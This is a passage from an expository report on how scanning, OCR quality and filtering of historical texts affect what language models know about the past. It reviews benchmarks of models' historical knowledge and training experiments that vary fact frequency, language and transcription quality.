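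Quality classifiers make larger cuts. To produce FineWeb-Edu, developers asked a Llama 3 model to rate how educational a sample of pages was, then trained a classifier on its ratings. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 reduces FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Lowering the threshold to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, about 4 trillion more. A polemical pamphlet from 1840 would probably score poorly as teaching material, but these figures don't measure the filter's effect on old text in particular.

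Other filters use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a reference language model predicts a text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes removing documents from one web source if their perplexity was below 10 or above 1,000. The lower limit removes repetitive text, and the upper one removes gibberish. Old spelling, dialect and OCR errors also raise perplexity if the reference model was trained on clean modern prose.

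*propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb2 and found that the same processing left noticeably different amounts of advertising and high-quality content in each. It warned that a single quality threshold could be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. FineWeb2 does adjust several limits to each language, including those on average word length. But these adjustments are meant for web text and may not suit nineteenth-century text in a language whose spelling has since changed.

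Developers also remove duplicates, because repeated text tends to make models worse. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that 41,366 Harvard volumes, or 3.8 percent, were probably near-copies of others, including new editions with almost the same text. They marked these volumes but left them in so that users could decide whether to remove them. Langlais and colleagues found very few duplicates in their early tests and suggest that large institutions avoid scanning the same texts twice. Removing copies loses some evidence of what people read, but it keeps widely reprinted writers from dominating the corpus.

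### Racist text and the evidence of racism

Many developers also remove text that software flags as toxic. Some block listed websites, some drop every document containing a listed word, and others use classifiers. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found that methods designed for the modern web work badly on the old texts in Common Corpus. In one collection of historical newspapers, "bitch", which is on commonly used word lists, always referred to a dog or another animal. A classifier trained on web text tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, which are common in old headlines. It also seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

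They therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon, on passages that a Llama 3.1 model had rated. It scores each passage from 0 to 3 for racism, sexism, religious bias, bias against disabled people, and violence, and adds up the scores. Passages that total 4 to 6, or that score 3 in one category and 0 in the rest, stay in the corpus with a content warning written by another model. Passages that total 7 or more go to a model that rewrites them to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the original style and wording as possible. Because each score stops at 3, a passage can reach 7 only by scoring in at least three categories, so a page of the most virulent racism would get only a warning if it scored 0 in the other four.

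If a developer keeps newspaper pages from the 1890s that contain slurs and stereotypes, a model may learn to repeat them. If the developer removes those pages, the model loses evidence of how openly respectable newspapers printed such things, and it may describe the period as kinder than it was. Filtering may also remove victims' accounts, because the models that Arnett and colleagues tested were very sensitive to any description of violence, and a witness's account of a massacre describes violence in detail.

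Rewriting may be worse for the historical record than deletion. When a passage contained nothing but a toxic belief, the model rewrote all of it "in an anti-toxic manner". A newspaper that campaigned for segregation could then appear in the training text as an opponent of it, with no sign that the argument is modern. Arnett and colleagues call over-correction almost as harmful as under-correction and set lenient thresholds for that reason. No more than 3 percent of texts in any category received the highest severity score, so most of the corpus is not rewritten, but the affected passages are the ones a historian of racism would most want to read.

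Cargnelutti and colleagues, by contrast, left the text of the Harvard books as written and warned users that it contains racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. This preserves the historical evidence but leaves whoever trains a model on the books to deal with that content.

### Whose text the filters discard

Most measurements of what filters remove are of modern writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that quality filters often systematically exclude communities and topics. It cites a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that filters trained on Wikipedia and web pages popular with Reddit users tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

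The most detailed test, *Data Caricatures*, examined African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. It ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts that software had labelled as either African American Language or white mainstream English. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. Two of the other three had used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, although one might expect that to make a filter favor white mainstream English.

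C4, a web corpus from Google, exists in versions with and without filtering by a list of banned words. Filtering reduced the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8 percent, but reduced the number of documents labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37 percent.

Those labels are unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and recognized features of African American Language in fewer than a third of the texts that the software had labelled with at least 80 percent probability. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of 16 filters used the same 80 percent cut-off, so some filters may simply have been rejecting junk. In a second test, which avoided this problem by using known sources, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics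 or tweets. The researchers point out that such transcripts are rare online and suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

The study doesn't show how the same filters would treat older records of Black speech, such as the interviews with formerly enslaved people that government workers wrote down in dialect in the 1930s. The dialect, and the slurs in some of the interviews, would probably make the filters more likely to remove them.

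### What the companies do not disclose

*Data Caricatures* could not examine the corpora used to train GPT-4o and Llama 3 because they were not available. Even companies that let anyone download their models rarely release the training text, and Arnett and colleagues describe data as the area where openness lags the most. Some developers publish a total number of tokens, but the total doesn't show how many came from books, which decades and languages they cover, what the filters removed, or whether a model rewrote any of the text.

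The open corpora are a poor guide to these details because they contain only what their builders could legally share. A company that scans used books, as Anthropic did, might have a collection less tilted toward English than Harvard's, or more tilted if it bought mainly from American dealers.

A corpus's size also doesn't determine its influence in training, because developers can use the same text more than once. Luo and colleagues went through their corpus about 2.6 times. Langlais and colleagues trained the larger of their two models on all of Common Corpus, then three times on a filtered part of it. A company that valued old books could repeat them four times and nearly quadruple their share, while another could leave them out. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the Harvard project with unrestricted gifts, but this doesn't show whether either company trained a model on the books.

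*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that the builders of a multilingual corpus excluded every web document with a quality score below 0.8 and did not keep the original data. The rule is public, but the project's own files can no longer show whose writing it excluded.

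## Tests of what models know about the past

Companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on, so researchers test the finished models. They ask a model about many places and periods, mark its answers against a key prepared by historians or examiners, and look for subjects on which it does worse. The tests don't change the training text, so a low score can reveal a gap in knowledge but not its cause.

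### A test built on 600 past societies

The broadest test draws on Seshat, a databank that historians, archaeologists and social scientists have been building since 2011 to compare past societies. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned part of it into a fixed set of questions for comparing models in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. The benchmark has about 36,000 records on more than 600 societies, mostly from between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution.

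Each record states whether a society had a certain characteristic, such as writing or a hereditary elite. Direct evidence is often missing, so Seshat's researchers use four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. For example, they marked professional military officers as "inferred present" in the French kingdom between 987 and 1150, noting that the constable was one of the crown's four great officers under Philip I. Hauser and colleagues told each model to act as a history expert, showed it four solved examples, and had it explain its reasoning before choosing an answer.

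"Present" was correct for 47 percent of the questions, so a model could score 47 percent by giving that answer every time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four answers equal weight. If $n_c$ is the number of questions whose correct answer is $c$, and $r_c$ is how many of those the model got right, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{c=1}^{4}\frac{r_c}{n_c}.$$

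A model that always answers "present" gets every question right when that is the correct answer and every other question wrong, so its balanced accuracy across the four possible answers is 25 percent, the same as random guessing.

In August 2024 the researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6 percent for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. One of the researchers had expected chatbots to do much better, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a Vienna institute where several of the researchers work. A simpler version of the test had only "present" and "absent" as answers, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 57.6 and 63.2 percent on it, which suggests that telling evidence from inference was not their only difficulty.

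Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists the plain percentages of correct answers, which are also unimpressive. GPT-3.5 got 44.4 percent right and Llama-3.1-8B got 38.9 percent, so both would have done better by always answering "present". The general instructions may have lowered some models' scores because, as printed in the paper, they match the letters B, C and D to different answers than the questions do. The solved examples use the same lettering as the questions, so a strong model could work out which to follow, but a weak one might not.

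GPT-4-Turbo had scored 95.8 percent on an older multiple-choice test of high-school world history, so the same model could look excellent or poor depending on how far the questions went beyond the textbook.

These results now describe an earlier generation of models. The Stanford AIMS Lab page lists only the original seven models. Dedicated reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) found that nobody had systematically tested them on historical tasks. The 2024 scores are therefore a poor guide to how much current models know about these societies, though the pattern across regions and periods is still informative.

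### Scores by region

Europe came sixth of eight regions, although it should have come near the top if models knew most about the places with the most digitized text.

| Region | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 2,178 | 42.1% | 37.8% | 49.2% |
| Central and South Asia | 8,140 | 40.7% | 36.6% | 46.7% |
| North America | 1,915 | 40.4% | 35.5% | 46.3% |
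| North Africa and West Asia | 8,525 | 39.5% | 34.7% | 46.1% |
| East and Southeast Asia | 8,432 | 39.4% | 35.7% | 44.7% |
| Europe | 4,828 | 38.9% | 33.9% | 44.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,547 | 36.5% | 37.3% | 42.6% |
| Oceania | 1,012 | 35.5% | 33.0% | 38.0% |

The models scored lowest on Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, as we would expect if a shortage of text were the cause. But the region names are misleading, because Seshat covers only 35 small areas and the societies that occupied them. "North America" is mostly the area around Cahokia, a Native American city near modern St. Louis. "Europe" includes Iceland, Crete and the Lena River valley in Siberia. The models averaged 41.6 percent on the Paris Basin and 33.5 percent on the Lena valley, a wider gap than that between Latin America and Oceania.

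The test covers only two areas in sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4-Turbo scored 44.4 percent on the inland delta of the Niger, the same as its average for Europe, but only 25.2 percent on the coast of Ghana, no better than guessing. The shortage of text about the Ghanaian coast can't fully explain the low score, because GPT-4o, a related model, scored 39.2 percent on the same 243 questions.

### Better scores for earlier periods

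The models did worst on recent centuries, even though far more text survives from them. This result is harder to explain by differences in digitization alone.

| Period | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 349 | 45.1% | 55.3% |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 464 | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 2,499 | 39.7% | 45.6% |
| 500–1000 CE | 6,367 | 39.0% | 44.2% |
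| 1500–2000 CE | 6,604 | 35.7% | 38.7% |

Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge of early societies well but struggle with the complexity of later ones. Many questions about early societies may also need no specific knowledge. One solved example is whether people in a "Pre-Ceramic Period" from 7800 to 7200 BCE wrote fiction. A model can answer that without having read anything about them, because writing was not invented until thousands of years later. General reasoning is not much help with another question, which is whether rituals in Japan between 1568 and 1603 involved mutilation.

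The mix of questions can also affect comparisons between periods. The models averaged 43.4 percent on social complexity, which includes topics such as government buildings, but 36.0 percent on religion and ideology. If questions about ideology are more common for later periods, that alone would lower the later scores. The score expected from guessing can also differ between periods. The benchmark has only 34 questions for 10,000 to 8000 BCE, and several models scored exactly 33.3 percent on them. Probably only three of the four answers occur in that group, which would raise the score for guessing from 25 to 33 percent.

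The early questions also do not test the effect of scanning old records, because nobody in 7000 BCE left written ones. A model can learn about societies of that time only from modern archaeology. The result counts against the idea that models always know more about periods that left more text, but it is weak evidence about unequal digitization.

A fairer comparison would ask the same question about every date. Economic statistics allow this, and they give the opposite result. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a study published by the US Federal Reserve, found that models recalled some recent figures precisely but did worse on older figures. The models also mixed up figures from neighboring periods.

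*What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* compared six models' accounts of the US labor force from 1850 to 2024 with census data. The models did well on 1850 to 1880 and 1950 to 2024, but struggled with 1900 to 1940. All six showed this pattern regardless of size or design, and the study suggests that the cause is a gap in their training data. Copyright restricts many primary sources from the early twentieth century, and there is little material about the period online.

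This is the closest any of these tests comes to the twentieth-century gap in open book collections, but the dates don't match well. Because of copyright, those collections have many books from the 1900s and few from the 1950s, yet the models did poorly on the 1900s and well on the 1950s. Later statistics and commentary might make up for the shortage of books from the 1950s. Or the years from 1900 to 1940 may be harder to guess, because the mix of jobs was changing quickly as Americans left farms for factories and offices.

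Models may also be bad at this kind of question in general. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models know how income, health, education and behavior vary across real populations, and found that they did poorly overall. That weakness could lower every score in the occupations study, but it wouldn't explain why models scored worse on one forty-year period than on the periods just before and after it.

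### National history and world history

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from exams that people in 52 countries had written for local use. Some history exams covered the region's own past and others covered world history, so a model's scores on the two can be compared within the same language. In a comparison using 11,148 questions, GPT-4o did better on world history in every language that had both kinds of exam except Telugu.

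Since both exams were in the same language, poor command of the language is unlikely to explain the difference, but difficulty might. A national exam can cover local politics and minor battles in detail, while a world history exam may stay with famous events. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate regional knowledge from difficulty and academic level in their results overall. They also labelled whole exams rather than individual questions, so a "regional" exam could contain questions about the wider world.

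*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with students on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each model answered 112 short questions in Polish three times and wrote essays on every topic offered. Students averaged 44.1 percent over the three years, while every model ranked at or above the 94th percentile of students each year.

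Six of the eight models still did worse on Polish history than on world history, by 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points. The gap was negligible for the two best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 96.6 and 96.2 percent overall. Trzoss and colleagues also cite HiBenchLLM, an earlier benchmark in which models did worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, including French history.

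The total scores overstate what the models know, because essays supplied half the available points and almost every model got nearly full marks for them. Markers gave essays that argued the wrong side an average of 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for the others. The comparison of Polish and world history uses only the short questions, so it avoids this problem.

As scores approach 100 percent, the largest possible gap also shrinks. If a model averages 96 percent on two equally weighted halves of an exam, the halves can't differ by more than 8 points. But this can't be the whole reason for the negligible gaps, because xAI's Grok 4 ranked third overall, only slightly behind the leaders, but scored 97.6 percent on world history and 91.7 percent on Polish history. The share of available points it lost was more than three times as large on the Polish questions as on the world history questions.

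The best models may have seen the answers in training. The exams and official marking schemes are online, and Trzoss and colleagues can't rule out that developers used them. On the short questions, the models scored zero on 6.9 percent of their answers for the 2023 exam, 5.9 percent for 2024 and 11.3 percent for 2025. Students found the 2025 exam no harder than the 2023 one, so the jump could mean that the models had seen less of the newest exam. But the models' average total was lowest for 2023, which would be unexpected if they had memorized the older exams.

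Of the six exam questions that the examination board's reports list as hardest for students, two concern French rulers and one concerns Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Questions about Poland were evidently not harder for everyone, and Polish teenagers have spent years studying their country's past. Six questions are too few to be conclusive, but a question's difficulty clearly depends on what a student or a model has learned from.

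Many of the models' mistakes had little to do with missing facts. On a question that involved identifying the oldest of three quoted documents, models recognized the documents but put them in the wrong order. Other models judged the order of events in two chronicle passages from the content alone, without considering when and why the passages were written. Models disagreed most on the twentieth century and communist Poland, while their scores on antiquity were nearly perfect. This resembles the pattern in HiST-LLM, but here questions about different periods also cover different subjects, such as communist Poland and the ancient Mediterranean, so period alone may not explain the difference.

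### Reading texts from elsewhere and earlier

A model needs less knowledge of its own when the user supplies the source, so reading tests can show whether unfamiliar material still causes trouble. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 567 passages in which ethnographers described rituals in 73 cultures. The models had to identify features of each ritual, such as dancing or purification. The main set had 115 features, and a smaller set had six.

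The researchers scored the models with a measure called F1. It combines precision $P$, the share of reported features that were really there, with recall $R$, the share of real features that the model reported:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best model scored 0.41 on the main set, where 1 is perfect. A single expert coded nearly all of the features in that set, so some of the models' mistakes may be defensible readings. For the smaller set, two people coded each passage and agreed only moderately. The features they disagreed on also tended to be hard for the models.

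Most models did slightly worse on texts from Oceania and North America than on those from other regions, so the regional pattern doesn't simply favor the West. Ethnographers in North America have mostly written about Indigenous peoples, so the low scores there don't show that models misread the continent's dominant culture. The regional differences could also come from writing style or the complexity of the rituals.

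Six of the models were given the passage to read, but Perplexity Sonar, which searches the web, received only the names of the ritual and the culture and the author, date and title of the ethnography. It did significantly better on European rituals than on those from any other region. Because Sonar had to rely on what it could find online or had learned in training, its result bears more directly on uneven digitization than those of the other six. However, Goodall and colleagues did not test another web-enabled model under the same conditions.

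Old language poses a related problem. Levchenko (2026), in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, measured the perplexity of sentences from five Italian works printed between 1610 and 1689. If a text has $T$ tokens and the model gives each actual token a probability $p_t$ based on those before it, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

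The five works exist online mainly as page images, so models are unlikely to have learned from their text. Levchenko transcribed them, had another model rewrite each sentence in modern Italian, and checked the results by hand. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The old sentences had on average 2.42 times the perplexity of the modern versions. For Manzoni's *I promessi sposi*, a nineteenth-century novel well known to Italian students and reproduced on many websites, the ratio was 1.70.

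Manzoni also wrote two centuries later, in an Italian much closer to today's, so the novel's presence online may not explain the whole difference. Genre mattered as well. The ratio was 3.22 for an academic preface of 1687 and 1.81 for a set of historical portraits published two years later. Levchenko concludes that famous works make misleading tests, because a model that does well on Manzoni may still do poorly on an ordinary book from an archive.

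Spelling was a minor obstacle. Early printers often used a long form of the letter *s* that looks like an *f*, and it accounted for about 79 percent of the extra tokens that the old texts needed. But replacing it with a modern *s* in the preface of 1687 raised the perplexity further, perhaps because the modern spelling didn't match the old vocabulary and grammar.

Telling the model that the text to follow was seventeenth-century Italian cut perplexity by 58 percent on average. The model's internal representations of the old and modern sentences were very similar, so it seems to have captured much of the meaning even when it couldn't predict the words. All the perplexity figures come from one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

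### What the answer keys leave out

Any imbalance in Seshat carries over to the test, because Seshat supplies the answer key. Research assistants filled Seshat mostly from English-language publications, and English also dominates the web text that most models learn from. The models may therefore have learned from the same books that the assistants consulted. That would raise scores for places that English-speaking scholars have studied closely, and it might help explain why Latin America, with its well-known Aztec and Inca sites, scored highest. Hauser and colleagues expect the test to become more demanding for Latin America, China, Japan, Egypt and the Middle East as they add scholarship in other languages.

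Errors in the answer key are probably a smaller problem. Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 records, and the researchers' past experience suggests that review changes less than 5 percent of records. Future keys could include unchecked output from language models, in which case later models would score higher for repeating the mistakes of earlier ones. A related project used language models to gather data on crises in 571 past societies, and *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder 2026) describes the work people then had to do to check the data.

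National exams test an even narrower range of history, because examiners choose questions that a well-taught student can answer, and those questions are about events that textbooks already cover. A model can get full marks on a Polish history exam without knowing anything about a village whose court records nobody has transcribed.

### Whether scale closes the gap

The 2024 results show little sign that larger models help the least-covered regions most. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, HiST-LLM scores rose by 9 to 11 points in six regions but by only about 5 in sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. The two models differ in more than size. Regional gaps are also small when scores are close to guessing, so they were likely to widen somewhat as models improved. Meta's Llama 3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it comes in several sizes. The 70-billion-parameter version outscored the 8-billion-parameter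 version by 12.1 points on North America, 6.6 on sub-Saharan Africa, 6.0 on Oceania and 4.0 on East and Southeast Asia.

By 2026 the two best models in the Polish study had nearly closed the gap between their scores on national and world history, at least on that exam. Model size, better training text, longer reasoning or exposure to the exams themselves may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell which did.

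Models still score low on harder tests. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) gave models research tasks based on the imperial examination once used to select Chinese officials. In one set of results, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 34.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 19.3 and GPT-5.2 averaged 14.8. The tasks test historical research as well as recall, so the low scores don't only reflect missing knowledge. But they do show that a model can get near-perfect marks on a school exam and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere.

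Even a perfect score on every such test would show knowledge only of the history that scholars have already written up. In a hypothetical example, archives in two regions each hold evidence of 1,000 facts. Historians have published 800 of region A's facts and 100 of region B's, and test writers can use only the published ones. A model that knows 95 percent of the published facts about each region scores 95 percent on both tests, but it knows 760 facts about region A and 95 about region B.

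Historians have published a share $d$ of the facts in the archives, and the model knows a share $k$ of those. The exam measures $k$, but the model's share of everything in the archives is $dk$. A better model trained on the same published text can raise $k$ to 100 percent, but in this example it would still know eight times as many facts about region A. To raise $d$, people have to open the remaining boxes and transcribe or write about what they find.

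## Experiments that change the text a model learns from

Researchers have to train models themselves to find out whether a model lacks a fact because its training text lacked it, since a low test score could have other causes. They change how often a fact appears, how clean the transcription is or how old the text is, and keep everything else as similar as possible.

### How often a fact has to appear

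Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to count the training documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, only 33 percent contained the answer, and another 27 percent had something relevant. Accuracy still rose with the count. The largest version of the open model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

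Questions about rare facts might be harder than questions about common ones. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so their results show only that the answers were easy to find, and the facts could still be hard to remember.

Retraining provides better evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, Google's web corpus. They then took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on what was left. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer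 steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to explain the large drop on the deleted subjects. Text about a subject seems to cause a model to know about it. But because the experiment deleted all the relevant documents at once, it can't show how much more a model learns from 100 documents than from 10.

Invented facts allow finer control because researchers know exactly how often the model has seen them. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 fictional people into ordinary web text. Each biography appeared a set number of times (1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 256). The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 appearances.

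With a curve of this shape, the same ratio of text can have very different effects. If facts about one region appear 50 times each and facts about another appear 5 times each, a model might learn many facts about the first region and almost none about the second. If the counts were 5,000 and 500, also a 10 to 1 ratio, it might learn both sets equally well. Uneven scanning should therefore matter most for facts that are neither famous nor completely obscure, which probably include a lot of local history.

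The exact thresholds won't carry over to commercial models, which are far larger and train on trillions of tokens. Lu and Zhang's model for this test had about 42 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens. Frequency alone also doesn't determine what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned some facts with 10 or fewer mentions and forgot some with more than 1,000. Wording matters too. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could recall a fact only if they had been trained on it in several wordings, and others in which the knowledge faded unless later text repeated it. Hundreds of books describe a famous battle in different words, but an entry in a parish register may exist in only one wording, however often a developer repeats the file.

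A larger model can make up for some of this. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, checked more than 8,900 scholarly references from 38 models. They found that the quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's number of parameters $N$ and how much training text there is on the topic, $F$:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\log N+c\log F)}}.$$

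The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from fitting the curve to the data. Size and topic frequency alone explained 60 percent of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94 percent within individual families. If one topic has a hundredth as much text as another, a model needs $100^{c/b}$ times as many parameters to recall it equally well. Any single model will do worse on the topic with less text, although the gap is small once recall of both is close to perfect.

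*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* suggests that the gains from adding text may be less gradual. The 2025 paper treats a model as having limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces its average error most. If text full of facts makes up too small a share of the training mixture, that capacity goes to ordinary web text instead. The model learns the facts only when the share of factual text, or the model's size, passes a threshold. The whole Harvard collection would supply less than 2 percent of a large training run, so a modest increase in scanning could make almost no difference or a large one, depending on where the threshold lies. The theory assumes an ideally trained model and facts that all appear equally often, so it can't give the threshold for a real archive.

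Adding more web text may not do much to change which facts are rare. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora, including C4 and Wikipedia, and found that questions with few relevant documents in one corpus tended to have few in the others. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. None of the five was mainly scanned text. Common Corpus overlaps very little with the web text that Langlais and colleagues compared it with, so archives may be one of the few large sources that could make a difference.

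Developers could also lose rare facts without noticing. Lu and Zhang studied a training method that uses less computation by rounding numbers to 4 bits. On web text, it increased the model's average prediction error by about 2 percent, but the model had to see a fact 1.52 times as often to recall it equally well. Rare facts have little weight in an average over all tokens, so a developer who checked only the average could accept the method and lose much of what the model would have learned about poorly documented places.

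### Records in another language

Much of the world's unscanned paper is not in English, and scanning it may do little for people who ask questions in English. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much models carry over from one language to another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They put 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 documents about each fact into the training text in each of two languages, then tested the models in both. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of documents about a fact in languages A and B, they estimated accuracy on questions in language A as

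$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B.$$

The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ gives the value of a document in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. For a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, the average in both directions was 0.9 percent, so about 110 documents in Arabic would be needed to match one in English. The ratio was 1.9 percent for English and Russian, and 5.9 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters.

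This failure can occur even without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, and found no measurable transfer between them, even at 7 billion parameters. When they used a dictionary to convert Arabic text word by word into English tokens, the figure for English and Arabic rose to as much as 12.6 percent.

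These models are small, and commercial models are trained on far more text, including translations and bilingual pages that could link their languages. Still, the result suggests that digitizing an Egyptian newspaper may not improve a model's English answers about Cairo. It would probably help its Arabic answers much more.

### What bad transcription costs

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) provide the clearest evidence that digitization itself affects models. Talkie is a vintage language model, meaning one trained only on text from before a chosen date. While preparing it, they trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR text achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Removing obvious garbage from the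 OCR text with simple rules raised this to about 70 percent.

In their sample page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" became "Emerald Cit4" and stray symbols broke up many other words. A model that learns from such a page spends part of its training predicting noise. Misread names probably also reduce the model's exposure to a fact. If OCR software spells a village's name in six different ways, 60 mentions may become only 10 under each spelling.

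Because the texts were the same, neither older gaps in the record nor a different choice of books can explain the difference. But Levine and colleagues don't give the size of the models or list the texts, and the 63 tests measured general performance, not knowledge of the past. The texts were also in English, for which OCR software and cleaning rules are unusually good.

A model can learn less from scripts and typefaces that OCR software reads badly, both because fewer of their pages pass a developer's quality filter and because the model learns less from each page that does. Luo and colleagues, for example, kept only Harvard books that scored above 92 for OCR quality, although the collection's average is 88. In an invented example, a library scans 100 books in a clear typeface and 100 in a difficult one. If 80 of the clear books pass the filter and teach 70 percent as much as clean text,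 they are equivalent to 56 clean books. If 30 of the difficult books pass and teach 30 percent as much, they are equivalent to 9. The model therefore learns about six times as much from the books in the clear typeface.

A stricter filter partly trades one loss for the other. Only legible pages remain, so a model learns more from each page, but it has fewer books to learn from. Cheap Victorian newspapers may suffer both losses, since the words that distinguished them from more expensive papers were often OCR errors.

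Better OCR software would reduce the problem, but Levine and colleagues found that newer systems sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages. This is almost the reverse of "over-historicization", and it is worse for a model that must contain no information from after 1930. The team is therefore building its own OCR system to transcribe the corpus again.

### Old text against modern text

Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web pages from FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computing.

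The twin did better on average, mainly on tests of knowledge, while the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Many questions concerned things that nobody could have known in 1930, and dropping them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

This pair of models is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a large archive and the web, but their training corpora differ in several ways. FineWeb is newer than talkie's corpus, has no OCR errors from old print, and consists of web pages instead of books and patents. Separating the effects of these differences would require at least a third model, trained on recent books scanned with the same OCR software.

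The style of the test questions also matters. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text up to 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard books. They tested it and other models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Removing questions on modern topics did not significantly change TypewriterLM's score. They then had another model rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

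| Model | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie (text to 1930) | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (web text to 2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern text) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The rewriting lowered the modern models' scores by 7 and 12 points and raised TypewriterLM's by nearly 4. Talkie's small gain was not significant. Unfamiliarity with modern English therefore explains some of the vintage models' apparent weakness, but not all of it, because Qwen3-4B still outscored talkie on the rewritten questions despite having less than a third as many parameters.

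Vintage models also recall less history than their training dates might suggest. Luo and colleagues asked them about events from Wikipedia's timelines, and counted an answer as fully correct only if it gave the year and added something that wasn't in the question. The better version of TypewriterLM did this for 6.2 percent of events before its cutoff. Talkie scored 34.5 percent as a chat model, but only 2.9 percent before post-training. Post-training probably taught it more about answering questions than about history, so a low score from an untuned model may reveal little about what it learned. The researchers also kept only questions that a recent Google model could answer, which favored events that are well known today.

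Ranke-4B is a family of models from a team of economic historians. The models learned from 80 billion tokens and have cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In principle, comparing two of them shows what the text from the years between their cutoffs adds, without also switching from scanned pages to the web. This tests the effect of era better than comparing talkie with its twin, but it still can't show how a different selection of text from the same years would change a model.

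### Later facts in old text

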